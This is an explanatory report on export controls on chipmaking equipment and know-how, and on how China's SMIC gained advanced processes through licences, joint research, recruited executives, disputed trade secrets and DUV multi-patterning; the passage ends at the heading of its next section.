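# Export controls on advanced chipmaking and the transfer of foreign know-how to China

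## What a chip factory must know, and what the export rules restrict

Export controls are laws that require a company to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Since 2018 the United States has used them to hold back China's production of advanced computer chips. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the other leading makers of chipmaking machines, have adopted narrower controls. The US rules come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The official reasons, given in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), are that advanced chips could help China modernise its armed forces, design weapons and run mass surveillance, and that making them at home would give China another way to get them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.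 Export Controls and China* (2025), China set a goal in 2014 of building a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030.

A chip factory needs know-how as well as machines, though much of the public argument concerns the machines, which are large and expensive and come from a handful of companies. Know-how is the knowledge needed to build and run the factory, whether it is written down or held in experienced people's heads. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. Foreign companies and their former staff have passed know-how to Chinese chipmakers through licences, joint ventures, recruitment, service contracts and, according to prosecutors, theft. Whether a transfer needed permission depends on the kind of knowledge and where it came from.

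### From bare wafer to working chip

A fab is a factory that makes chips on discs of silicon called wafers. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips that other companies design. An advanced fab uses wafers 300 millimetres across, each with room for hundreds of identical chips, and builds all the chips on a wafer at the same time, layer by layer.

Each layer starts with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor over the whole wafer, in the most demanding cases one layer of atoms at a time. Another machine spins a light-sensitive coating on top. In lithography, a scanner projects the image of a patterned plate, called the mask, onto the coating, one patch of the wafer at a time, and a developing liquid then washes part of the coating away. Etching cuts into the film where the coating is gone, usually with a plasma (an electrically charged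 gas), and the cut must stop at the right depth everywhere on the wafer. In some rounds, an implanter fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. Cleaning tools remove leftover coating and stray particles, and inspection tools check that the lines are the right width and line up with the layer beneath. The cycle repeats for dozens of patterned layers, taking many hundreds of steps and about three months in all.

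Lithography limits how fine a chip's pattern can be. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography prints with 193-nanometre light through a film of water, and DUV machines still pattern most of the layers in a modern chip. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5-nanometre light, which allows finer patterns in one exposure. To make that light, a laser strikes falling droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second inside a vacuum chamber. A fab without EUV can print somewhat finer patterns than a single DUV exposure allows by repeating exposure, deposition or etching steps, a technique called multi-patterning. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres (28, 14, 7, 5), though the number is now a label and not a measured size.

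Five companies hold 80 to 85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a statement to a House of Representatives subcommittee by a former official who worked on the controls and wants them tightened. ASML, of the Netherlands, makes lithography scanners and is the only supplier of EUV machines. Tokyo Electron, of Japan, is strong in the tools that coat and develop wafers and also sells deposition, etching and cleaning equipment. The other three are American. Applied Materials sells deposition and implantation equipment, among other tools, Lam Research sells etching and deposition equipment, and KLA sells inspection and measurement equipment. Machines account for 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab. Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023, and McGuire judged in 2025 that a fab using only Chinese equipment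 could probably make chips only at the 90-nanometre node, which the industry first sold in 2004.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Chip design is knowledge of what circuit to build. The design process produces a data file with the pattern for every layer of the chip. Many chip companies have this knowledge but own no fab, so they send their files to a foundry, which makes the chips.

A fab also needs a process recipe, which sets the order of the steps for making a given chip and the machine settings, such as temperatures, gas flows, exposure doses and etching times. Most of a recipe fits in documents and machine files, so its owner can license it and an employee can copy it. But two etching chambers of the same model can etch at slightly different rates, so engineers tune a recipe to their own equipment. A fab that receives someone else's recipe has a very good starting point but still needs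 months of adjustment.

Running and repairing the machines takes knowledge that belongs largely to their makers. Some of it is in manuals and diagnostic software, and field engineers have the rest, because they have seen a particular fault at another customer's site and remember what fixed it. Toolmakers sell this expertise as a service, and a fab can rely on it for years without learning to do the work itself.

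Managing yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is harder to specify, and tacit knowledge matters most here. When yield drops, engineers have to find the cause among hundreds of steps, using test results, inspection images and their memory of earlier failures.

A simplified calculation shows how strongly the reliability of each step affects yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose that a chip needs *n* steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability *p*. The yield is then *pⁿ*. With 600 steps, a 99.9% success rate per step gives a yield of about 55%, while 99.99% gives about 94% and 99.5% gives about 5%. Processing a wafer costs much the same however many of its chips work, so each good chip from the fab with a 55% yield costs about 1.7 times as much as one from the fab with a 94% yield, even though their machines are identical.

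Finding a faulty step can raise a fab's yield far more than improving the steps that already work well. If a process has 599 steps that each succeed 99.99% of the time and one that succeeds 70% of the time, and failures are independent, yield is about 66%. Perfecting all 599 good steps would raise it only to 70%, while bringing the bad step up to their standard would raise it to 94%. Real fabs are more complicated because failures cluster, some steps are far riskier than others, and memory makers include spare rows of cells to replace dead ones. Engineers still have to identify the faulty step, and because a wafer takes months to finish, they can be slow to discover a wrong guess. An engineer who has already brought a similar process into production at another company may know where to look in the first week.

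### The American rules, 2018 to 2026

The United States first restricted exports to individual companies. In 2018 it put Fujian Jinhua, a maker of DRAM (the working memory of computers), on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which specified exports need a licence. In 2019 American officials persuaded the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China altogether. The United States added the foundry SMIC to the Entity List in 2020.

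The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, shifted the focus of the controls from individual companies to China as a whole. It restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips and certain chipmaking machines, and limited the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese production. The bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more machines the following October. On 2 December 2024, the bureau extended the controls to 24 more types of tool, claimed new authority over machines made outside the United States, and restricted HBM, the stacked DRAM used beside AI processors. It also added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

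The most recent change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It requires licences for data centres that give Chinese companies remote use of large numbers of AI chips, and for AI-chip shipments to five more countries. It also formally repeals an earlier worldwide scheme for AI chips that the government had never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also narrows the ways a foundry can show that an advanced chip it makes for an outside designer is not a restricted AI chip. The rule does not change the controls on chipmaking equipment.

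### How the rules apply to a shipment

A company that receives an order from a Chinese fab has to check several things, any of which may mean it needs a licence.

The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a code. The first digit stands for the field (3 is electronics) and the letter for the kind of item: B for production and test equipment, D for software, and E for technology. Machines and the knowledge that goes with them therefore have separate entries. The codes added in December 2024 include 3B994 for certain tools that can support advanced production, 3D994 for their software, and 3E994 for the related technology (Blank Rome, 2024). Some machines need a licence for any customer in China, while others, such as those under 3B993 and 3B994, need one only for particular fabs. Since December 2024, a software key, the code that unlocks a program or a machine, has also needed a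 licence wherever its software does.

Export restrictions depend on the customer as much as the goods. A supplier needs a licence to send a company on the Entity List the exports specified in that company's entry. For some advanced fabs, a "Footnote 5" mark in the entry extends this requirement to certain foreign-made machines. The list's weakness is that it applies only to the entities it names, and the Congressional Research Service points out that these are often only parts of a firm and certain subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it that November for a year. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027, so for now a company's listing does not by itself restrict exports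 to its unlisted affiliates.

Officials can also impose a licence requirement more quickly than by publishing a rule. They can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which applies only to that company. The bureau can give the notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. In 2025 it told suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China. It had withdrawn the requirement by July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms.

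The restrictions also depend on what the factory makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even a spare valve, if the exporter knows it will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese site with advanced production. If the exporter cannot tell whether production there is advanced, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. The rule does not cover packaging and testing that leave the chip's technology level unchanged.

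The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* sets out which chips count as "advanced". A logic chip, which processes data, is advanced if it is made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or at any node if its transistors are non-planar, meaning that they rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. NAND, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives, stacks its cells in layers, and the regulation sets the threshold at 128 layers (McGuire's testimony gives 144). The logic and NAND tests date from October 2022, and the DRAM test has changed twice since then.

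| Rule | DRAM counts as advanced if it has |
|---|---|
| October 2022, kept in October 2023 | a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| December 2024 | a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre |
| January 2025 | a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, or a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

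Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. Cell area is easier to check on a finished chip. An area of 0.0026 square micrometres is a square about 51 nanometres on a side, and the December 2024 figure corresponds to a side of about 44. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) loosened the thresholds to cover more factories. *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a slide deck by officials Monroy, Chamberlain and colleagues, explains that the December figures matched the memory dies used in HBM3, while the January figures also cover those in the older HBM2. Through-silicon vias are the vertical wires that join stacked dies, so a high count points to memory meant for stacking. High memory density does too. For a stack, the regulation divides the capacity of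 all the dies by the footprint of one, so a stack of eight dies counts as eight times as dense as a single die.

These rules depend on what the exporter knows, and the Congressional Research Service observes that this standard limits a supplier's responsibility for where its goods end up. The bureau addresses this limit with a set of "red flags". For example, if a customer's building connects to another where advanced production takes place, the supplier must treat the two as one factory unless the bureau advises otherwise.

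The exporter must also ask who will help the customer. Since October 2022, the US-persons rule has restricted the support that Americans and US companies can give to advanced chip production in China, even when no US goods are involved.

The US can restrict machines built abroad only if it has jurisdiction over them. It claims jurisdiction mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends licensing to certain goods made abroad with US technology or containing products of that technology. Suppose a company in Singapore builds a deposition tool to its own design, using a controller chip that a foundry in Taiwan made with American etching machines. Under the December 2024 version of the rule, that chip brings the whole tool under US regulations if the tool is on the list of covered equipment and is going to a Footnote 5 fab or to any site in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM.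 A NAND plant is covered only if it is listed by name. McGuire considers the rule almost impossible to design around, since every such tool contains chips and nobody makes advanced chips without US technology.

The rule exempts covered machines shipped from 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, unless the company behind the shipment has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. South Korea and Taiwan are not among the 33. According to Monroy and colleagues, shipments from South Korea to the restricted fabs need an American licence only for the tools under 3B993, and only if South Korea has no equivalent control. A Taiwanese company shipping from Taiwan needs a licence for all the covered machines.

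How officials treat a licence application depends partly on who owns the fab. They start from a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs and a presumption of approval for fabs in China with American or allied owners. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, had even more favourable treatment, a standing authorisation for their Chinese plants, but the bureau ended it effective 31 December 2025. If a foreign product outside the rules does the same job as the American one, officials decide case by case. This concession matters more as more substitutes become available.

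### When the export is information

American regulations treat information as an export. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, from the Defense Department's export-control office, reproduces the legal definition of "technology" as information in any form, including speech, that is necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item, among other activities. SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, includes in the term what a visitor can learn by looking. A telephone call about etching settings can therefore need a licence, as a shipment of equipment can.

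If an engineer at an American toolmaker shares controlled technology with a Chinese colleague in the United States, even in conversation, the law treats it as an export to China. A September 2024 rule restricted technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design that succeeds today's fin-shaped ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security then issued a general licence so that Chinese and certain other foreign nationals already employed on such work could continue. The licence did not cover new recruits from those countries.

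The regulations also distinguish engineering drawings from the skill needed to use them. The term "build-to-print technology" covers what a capable manufacturer needs to make a part from drawings, without "detailed process or manufacturing know-how" and without further help from the supplier. This is similar to the difference between a process recipe and the experience needed to get good yields from it.

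American control over know-how is broad on paper, but it has gaps that bear directly on how Chinese fabs have learned. One comes from the definition of "use" technology. Under *Deemed Exports FAQs*, official guidance archived in 2013, information met that definition only if it covered all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Information on how to run a machine but not how to overhaul it did not qualify. Some codes now name these activities separately, and the rule on advanced fabs applies to any information subject to US regulations, so the gap is widest for help to factories below the thresholds.

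Origin is the more serious limit. A process that South Korean engineers developed in South Korea does not become US-origin technology when they describe it to a new employer in Hefei. The December 2024 extension does little about this, because the only foreign products it covers are equipment. In Monroy and colleagues' account of the rule, the codes for those products all begin with 3B, for equipment, and none with 3E, for technology. The rule can therefore bring a Taiwanese deposition tool under US jurisdiction because of one chip inside it, but it does not cover a Taiwanese engineer's advice on how to use the tool. The Congressional Research Service also lists training for Chinese staff, mature-node technology, and research and development among the parts of the supply chain that remain open to China.

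### Allied controls and trade-secret law

Know-how that did not come from the United States usually falls under the export controls and trade-secret law of the place it came from. Export controls protect a state's security. They depend on the item, the destination and the user, and they apply even when the owner of the technology wants to sell. Trade-secret law protects the owner of confidential business information that has commercial value and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It applies to any process node, but not to transfers the owner has agreed to. A foundry that licenses an old process to a Chinese partner commits no theft and may need no export licence. If an engineer downloads the same process and takes it to the same partner, the first employer's government may treat this as a crime, even though the partner ends up with the same documents.

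The Dutch and Japanese export controls are mainly lists of equipment. The Netherlands has never let EUV machines go to China. It began requiring export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners in September 2023 and for two older immersion models a year later. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its own list in July 2023. *Balancing the Ledger*, an assessment by the Washington research institute CSIS that followed the US revision of October 2023, noted that neither country's controls single out China and that allies had not copied the extraterritorial reach of the US rules.

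Two years later McGuire found that the allied lists of machines restricted for the whole of China were in line with the American one. He objected that both sides still allowed sales of certain DUV scanners, which only Dutch and Japanese companies make and which China needs for advanced chips. Unlike Washington, allied governments also allowed some sales to advanced fabs, largely left servicing unrestricted, and let Chinese toolmakers buy components unless the parts were specially designed for a controlled machine. McGuire advocates tighter rules and so has reason to stress these gaps, but American law does not fill them for equipment shipped from the Netherlands or Japan because of the exemption for 33 countries. The MATCH Act, a proposal in Congress, would press allies to close them.

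South Korea and Taiwan matter more for their people who know how to run chipmaking machines than for the machines they sell. Both combine export controls with trade-secret law. South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology lets the government designate "national core technologies", including advanced memory processes. A company that developed one with state research money needs approval to export it, and other owners must report the export in advance. A separate unfair competition statute covers ordinary trade secrets. Taiwan requires export licences for "strategic high-tech commodities" under its Foreign Trade Act, and its Trade Secrets Act sets heavier penalties for stealing a secret to use it abroad, including in mainland China. In 2022 Taiwan amended its National Security Act, which made it a crime against the state to take trade secrets in "national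 core key technologies" for the benefit of a foreign or hostile power.

These laws work best when there is tangible evidence, such as a file on a memory stick, a contract or photographs of a screen. Courts in most countries are reluctant to treat an employee's general skill and experience as the property of a former employer. An engineer who takes no documents to a Chinese fab, but recognises within a day which of 600 steps has gone wrong, may have passed on the old factory's most valuable knowledge while leaving little evidence for a prosecutor.

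## SMIC: licensed processes, joint research and recruited managers

SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's largest foundry and the first Chinese company to make 7-nanometre-class chips. On the way there, it licensed foreign know-how, hired people who had it, and developed more with foreign partners. A California jury found that it had also misappropriated trade secrets.

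### The hires from TSMC

Richard Chang founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000. He had spent 20 years at Texas Instruments, where he helped build and run ten fabs, and had then led Worldwide Semiconductor Manufacturing, a Taiwanese chipmaker. TSMC, another Taiwanese company and the world's largest foundry, took over Worldwide and left Chang without an executive post, according to *TSMC Wins Case on Chinese Rival SMIC in U.S. Court* (Liu, 2009).

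The new company had only 122 employees at the end of 2000, but it shipped 476,451 wafers in 2003. SMIC's *Form F-1 Amendment No.6* (2004), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, reports that from 2001 to 2003 the company spent about $1.67 billion on plant and equipment and $79 million on research and development. Since it spent 21 times as much on plant and equipment as on research, SMIC can have developed only a small part of its early know-how itself.

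In a complaint filed in a federal court in California in December 2003, TSMC (2003) accused SMIC of theft. It alleged that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them for trade secrets, and that a SMIC official had asked a manager still at TSMC to obtain process information and send it on. A Taiwanese court temporarily barred SMIC from hiring certain kinds of TSMC staff.

The companies settled in January 2005, before any court had ruled on the allegations. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, and each company licensed its patents to the other until the end of 2010. TSMC promised not to sue over the acts it had listed, but gave SMIC no licence to its trade secrets (TSMC 2005). That omission mattered more than the patent licence, because patents are already public and licensing them gives a competitor permission but no new knowledge, whereas the value of a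 process recipe lies in its secrecy.

TSMC sued SMIC again in August 2006. According to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*, the suit alleged that SMIC had broken the settlement and used TSMC's trade secrets in its processes at 0.13 micron (130 nanometres) and below, copying documents so closely that it reproduced their typing errors. In November 2009 the jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret questions. It also rejected SMIC's counterclaim that TSMC had broken the settlement (Longstreth 2009, *Litigator of the Week*).

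TSMC's lawyer was seeking up to $2 billion, which Longstreth thought would put SMIC out of business. Within a week of the verdict, the two companies settled for far less. SMIC accepted a judgment against it and agreed to pay $200 million, on top of the $135 million it had already paid under the first settlement. It also gave TSMC about 8% of its shares and a warrant that could raise the holding to about 10%. The new settlement ended the patent cross-licence (TSMC, 2009).

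This transfer has the firmest legal finding of any to SMIC. TSMC relied on trade-secret and contract law, and the finding came almost six years after its first complaint. By then SMIC had 10,000 employees and had moved on to processes two generations newer. TSMC declared its secrets fully protected, but the judgment could not remove the engineers' knowledge of how to bring a 130-nanometre process into production.

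### IBM's 45-nanometre process

In December 2007, while the second suit was under way, SMIC openly licensed its next major process, IBM's 45-nanometre technology, for use on 300-millimetre wafers. SMIC (2007) told the Hong Kong stock exchange that the licence covered "bulk CMOS", the standard way of building logic chips on ordinary silicon wafers, and that the company expected to use it to make phone and graphics chips.

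IBM provided help as well as the documents. Over the next 11 months SMIC installed equipment, formed a team to work with IBM's engineers and ran a first complete batch of wafers under test conditions that IBM had set. SMIC (2008) announced in December 2008 that the batch had produced working chips at good yields, but gave no figure. *SMIC completes 45nm process* (De Maesschalck, 2009) reports that the transfer finished in March 2009.

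The owner had agreed to the transfer, so it raised no trade-secret question, and American export policy was accommodating at the time. In October 2008 SMIC (2008) reported that US rules would let it start developing 32-nanometre logic in its own fabs from January 2009, and that it had individual licences to develop 32-nanometre flash memory at a fab it managed in Wuhan. A notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security confirms that SMIC was also a "validated end-user", a status that let approved Chinese factories receive certain controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. The bureau ended that status in December 2016. It said it did so at SMIC's request and not because of any activities of concern, in an account reproduced by Visual Compliance (2016).

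The IBM licence gave SMIC a working process in under a year, but it did not enable SMIC to develop later processes at the industry's pace. In its *Annual Report of Foreign Private Issuers* for 2009, SMIC said it expected to keep relying on other companies' licences to make certain advanced wafers. By 2015 it had reached 28 nanometres. Intel and Samsung were already selling chips at 16/14 nanometres, with TSMC close behind, according to Electronics360's *SMIC, Qualcomm, IMEC in 14nm Process Development Deal* (2015).

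### The 2015 venture with imec, Qualcomm and Huawei

The step to 14 nanometres was unusually hard because it replaced flat transistors with FinFETs. In a FinFET, the channel that carries the current is a thin raised fin, and the gate that switches the current wraps around three sides of it. Fabs therefore have to etch and coat very small upright structures, so a company that has only made flat transistors has much to learn.

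In June 2015 SMIC formed a research company in Shanghai with Huawei, Qualcomm and imec (Qualcomm, 2015). Huawei is a Chinese telecoms group that designs its own phone chips. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, invested through an affiliate. Imec is a Belgian research centre that develops chipmaking processes with most of the industry. China's leader and the king of Belgium attended the signing.

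According to SMIC (2015) and its partners, SMIC held a majority stake in the venture, which would develop a 14-nanometre process on SMIC's production line, starting from imec's know-how. SMIC could license the results for all its products, including those it made for other customers. The partners expected the venture to help China meet its national target of mass production at 16/14 nanometres by 2020. Chip designers would also be shareholders, which would let them test designs while the process was still changing.

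According to the partners, all this was lawful. DV Hardware quoted imec's chief executive, Luc Van den hove, as telling reporters that its investment was "very, very small" and that its support strictly followed export controls. But the sum invested is a poor measure of how much imec helped, because its contribution was knowledge. It is also hard to tell how much of that knowledge ended up in SMIC's products. The joint announcement describes only a plan, and SMIC's engineers would have had to turn a research process into one that a factory could run thousands of times with the same result.

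### Liang Mong-song

Two years after that signing, SMIC (2017) still listed 28 nanometres as its most advanced process. In October 2017 it appointed Liang Mong-song co-chief executive, alongside Zhao Haijun, and its chairman said Liang would help it close the gap with foreign competitors. Liang had more than 33 years' experience in the industry and over 450 patents. Lien and Shen reported in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?* that he had overseen advanced process research at TSMC and Samsung, and that the trade press expected him to take SMIC into FinFET production.

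The question in that headline came from TSMC's long legal fight over Liang's previous move, to Samsung. *不可避免揭露原則於我國實務之發展*, by the Taiwanese judge 呂 (2026), compares the rulings. Liang joined TSMC in 1992 and left in February 2009, after promising to keep its secrets and to stay away from competitors for two years. In October 2010, a South Korean university that Samsung sponsors listed him among its staff. In July 2011, a few months after the two years ran out, he took a senior research post at Samsung.

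TSMC asked Taiwan's intellectual property court to bar Liang from working at Samsung until the end of 2015. The court refused an interim order. At trial it forbade him to disclose TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff, but again declined to bar him from the job, because that would have extended a non-compete agreement that had already expired. The appeal judges imposed the ban. According to 呂, they found it hard to imagine Liang doing such a senior job at Samsung without infringing TSMC's secrets, and concluded that infringement might already have happened or was at least highly likely. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in August 2015. According to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), no Taiwanese court had previously barred an executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete agreement expired.

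The law firm's headline overstates the rulings, which found that infringement was possible or highly likely but did not find that Liang leaked anything. They also concerned Samsung, not SMIC. The employment ban ended almost two years before SMIC appointed him, and nothing in the rulings shows that he gave SMIC a document or a protected secret. He did bring experience. Samsung developed its own 14-nanometre FinFET process while he worked there, so he knew which problems to expect and roughly in what order. American export rules did little to restrict such a hire in 2017, because what a Taiwanese engineer had learned in Taiwan and South Korea was mostly not American technology.

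SMIC's *2019 Annual Report* lists 14 nanometres among its processes, so the company met the national target about a year early. In December 2020, it appointed Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as vice-chairman. Chinese media published a letter in which Liang resigned over the appointment. SMIC said it was trying to clarify his intentions, and its Shanghai shares fell by as much as 9.8%, Fortune (2020) reported. The South China Morning Post noted that the company still listed Liang as co-chief executive, and he stayed with the company.

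Liang's letter is the main source for the idea that one man transformed SMIC. In the version printed by Chinese media, he claimed to have taken the company from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, which he said would normally take more than ten. He was an aggrieved executive describing his own work, and in the same passage he credited the results to more than 2,000 engineers working under him.

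### Printing 7-nanometre chips without EUV

The U.S. Department of Commerce put SMIC on the Entity List that same month, citing its ties to China's military industry, and the Dutch government had never let it have an EUV machine. SMIC therefore had to print its finest patterns with DUV immersion lithography. A standard formula gives the limit of a single exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

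Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but the film of water in an immersion scanner raises it to 1.35. The factor k₁ covers everything else that affects sharpness, such as the shape of the light source, the mask and the light-sensitive coating. Engineers can lower k₁ by improving these, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure of repeating lines.

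A very good process might reach a k₁ of 0.28. With a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, the half-pitch is then 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nanometres, and the full pitch, from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, is 80. Even at the theoretical limit of 0.25, the pitch would be about 71. TSMC's first commercial 7-nanometre process, sold from 2018, has a minimum metal pitch of about 40 nanometres and a fin pitch of about 30. An immersion scanner cannot print either in one exposure, however much it is improved. EUV light, with an aperture of 0.33 and the same k₁, would give a half-pitch of about 11 nanometres, although fabs run EUV machines further from their resolution limit.

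Multi-patterning produces lines closer together than the scanner can print. In the self-aligned version, a fab whose scanner can print a pitch (the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines) of no less than 80 nanometres prints lines at that pitch and trims each to a width of 20. It lays a film 20 nanometres thick over everything, then etches straight down, which clears the film from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each line. The fab then dissolves the original lines, and the remaining walls of film serve as the stencil for the next etch. This is double patterning, and it ideally gives a pitch of 40 nanometres. Quadruple patterning uses the walls as the starting lines for a second round, which ideally halves the pitch again, to 20.

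These figures show why 7 nanometres was within SMIC's reach. At its limit, double patterning can produce the metal lines, which are 40 nanometres apart. Quadruple patterning can produce the fins, which are 30 nanometres apart, from lines printed 120 nanometres apart, a spacing that an immersion scanner manages comfortably. The method was also well established, since TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in American Affairs by an analyst who considers the American controls a failure, describes quadruple patterning as a well-known technique that SMIC was able to exploit.

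The method is expensive, however, because each round adds deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection. The walls also form continuous loops, so the fab has to cut them into separate pieces with further exposures. If a layer needs three exposures where EUV would need one, it takes three times as much scanner time, and a company that cannot freely buy more scanners produces fewer wafers with those it has.

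The extra exposures must also line up. When a fab cuts one line in a pattern with a 40-nanometre pitch and equal lines and gaps, the cut can be at most 10 nanometres out of place before it misses part of the line or damages the next one. At a 20-nanometre pitch the margin is 5 nanometres, and errors in the size of the cut reduce it further. Self-alignment removes one source of error, but errors in the width of the original line then make the gaps uneven. If the fab trims that line to 22 nanometres instead of 20, the finished gaps alternate between 22 and 18, and later etches will behave differently in the wide gaps and the narrow ones.

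Each additional step is another chance to fail. In the simplified yield model, adding 100 steps to a 600-step process cuts the yield from 55% to 50% if each step is 99.9% reliable, but by only about one percentage point if each is 99.99% reliable. Multi-patterning therefore reduces yield much less at a fab that already runs its steps well, which is where experienced staff make a difference. Analysts quoted by Reuters, in Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), describe SMIC's 7-nanometre yields as still weak.

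### What the teardowns found

SMIC has published little about these processes, so much of the public evidence comes from people who buy the products and take the chips apart. The best-known company doing this is TechInsights, a Canadian firm that measures the chips' layers with electron microscopes. In July 2022 it reported finding a 7-nanometre-class SMIC chip in a Bitcoin mining machine, and its first images suggested that the process was a close copy of TSMC's. A mining chip repeats a small circuit many times and needs little memory, so the finding did not show whether SMIC could make a complete processor. TechInsights found evidence that it could in September 2023, when it opened Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found that the main processor, the Kirin 9000S, was made with SMIC's N+2 process.

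Progress after that was slower. In 2025 TechInsights found N+2 again in a Huawei laptop chip that many had expected to be a 5-nanometre part. At the end of that year it identified a newer process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030 phone processor. N+3 packs transistors more tightly than N+2 but, by TechInsights' measurements, remains well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

The trade press nevertheless called N+3 a 5-nanometre-class process in volume production. American Affairs was sceptical, and wrote in early 2026 that no clear teardown was known of a 5-nanometre chip made by SMIC on a commercial scale. Part of the disagreement is about the label, since a process can be a real advance on 7 nanometres and still fall short of what other foundries sell as 5. There was also a rumour in China that some chips attributed to SMIC came from TSMC through intermediaries. Intermediaries had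 in fact obtained TSMC-made chips for Huawei, and China blacklisted TechInsights for its reporting on those chips.

A teardown is good evidence of what a fab can make. It shows a chip's pitches, its materials and usually its maker, but not the yield, because failed chips are not sold. It is weak evidence of how the maker learned the process. A close resemblance to TSMC's process could come from former TSMC staff, stolen files, SMIC's own study of TSMC's chips, or two companies solving the same problem with the same machines.

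### How much one recruit explains

Liang had exactly the experience that SMIC lacked, and the timing of the company's progress also suggests that he made a difference. SMIC had its first working 45-nanometre chips in 2008 and was still at 28 nanometres when he arrived in 2017. It reached 14 nanometres within about two years and was selling a 7-nanometre-class chip by 2022.

But the 14-nanometre project was already two years old when he came, and it had used imec's know-how from the start. He also can't have brought TSMC's 7-nanometre process with him, because he left TSMC in 2009, nine years before it sold such chips. If SMIC did copy that process, it must have learned about it from another source.

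Chiang Shang-yi, who had led TSMC's research for nine years and was at least as eminent as Liang, sat on SMIC's board as an outside director from December 2016 to June 2019. Before returning to SMIC as vice-chairman, he ran Hongxin, a start-up in Wuhan that planned to make 14- and 7-nanometre chips. Hongxin ran out of money, Chiang left in 2020 and the company closed without producing any chips commercially. Liang, by contrast, joined a foundry that had been producing chips for about 15 years. Its thousands of staff had already brought several processes up to volume, some of them licensed and some, according to the jury's findings, built partly on TSMC's secrets.

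IBM's licence probably matters mainly because the transfer gave SMIC's engineers practice in getting an advanced process working under expert supervision. The licensed 45-nanometre process used flat transistors, so the engineers could not have learned from it how to etch a fin.

McGuire estimates that an all-Chinese fab could manage only about 90 nanometres in 2025, which implies that no recruit could have got SMIC to 7 nanometres without foreign equipment. But SMIC had owned advanced foreign machines for years while it was stuck at 28 nanometres, so they cannot explain why it sped up. State money helps more to explain the timing. In 2018 two government-backed funds put about $1.7 billion into the subsidiary that runs SMIC's most advanced fabs, in return for just under half of it. SMIC also had a customer in Huawei, which badly needed the chips once American rules had cut it off from TSMC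 and could accept yields that most buyers would refuse to pay for.

A second Chinese company, Huali, may soon provide a better test. Four unnamed people told Reuters that Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, is preparing its own 7-nanometre process in Shanghai. Development began in 2025 at a fab that makes 22- and 28-nanometre chips, and three of the sources said that Huawei was helping. Dawn's report does not establish how Huali developed the process or how well it works. If the process reaches volume production, a company that Liang does not run will have made the same advance, using money, imported machines and help from a partner with previous experience of it.

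On this evidence, Liang probably saved SMIC years at 14 nanometres, where he had the most direct experience, and less time at 7 nanometres. Under the export rules of the time, the US government had much more control over SMIC's machines and IBM's licence than over SMIC's hiring of Liang.

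## Two Taiwanese partnerships: UMC with Fujian Jinhua, and Powerchip with Nexchip

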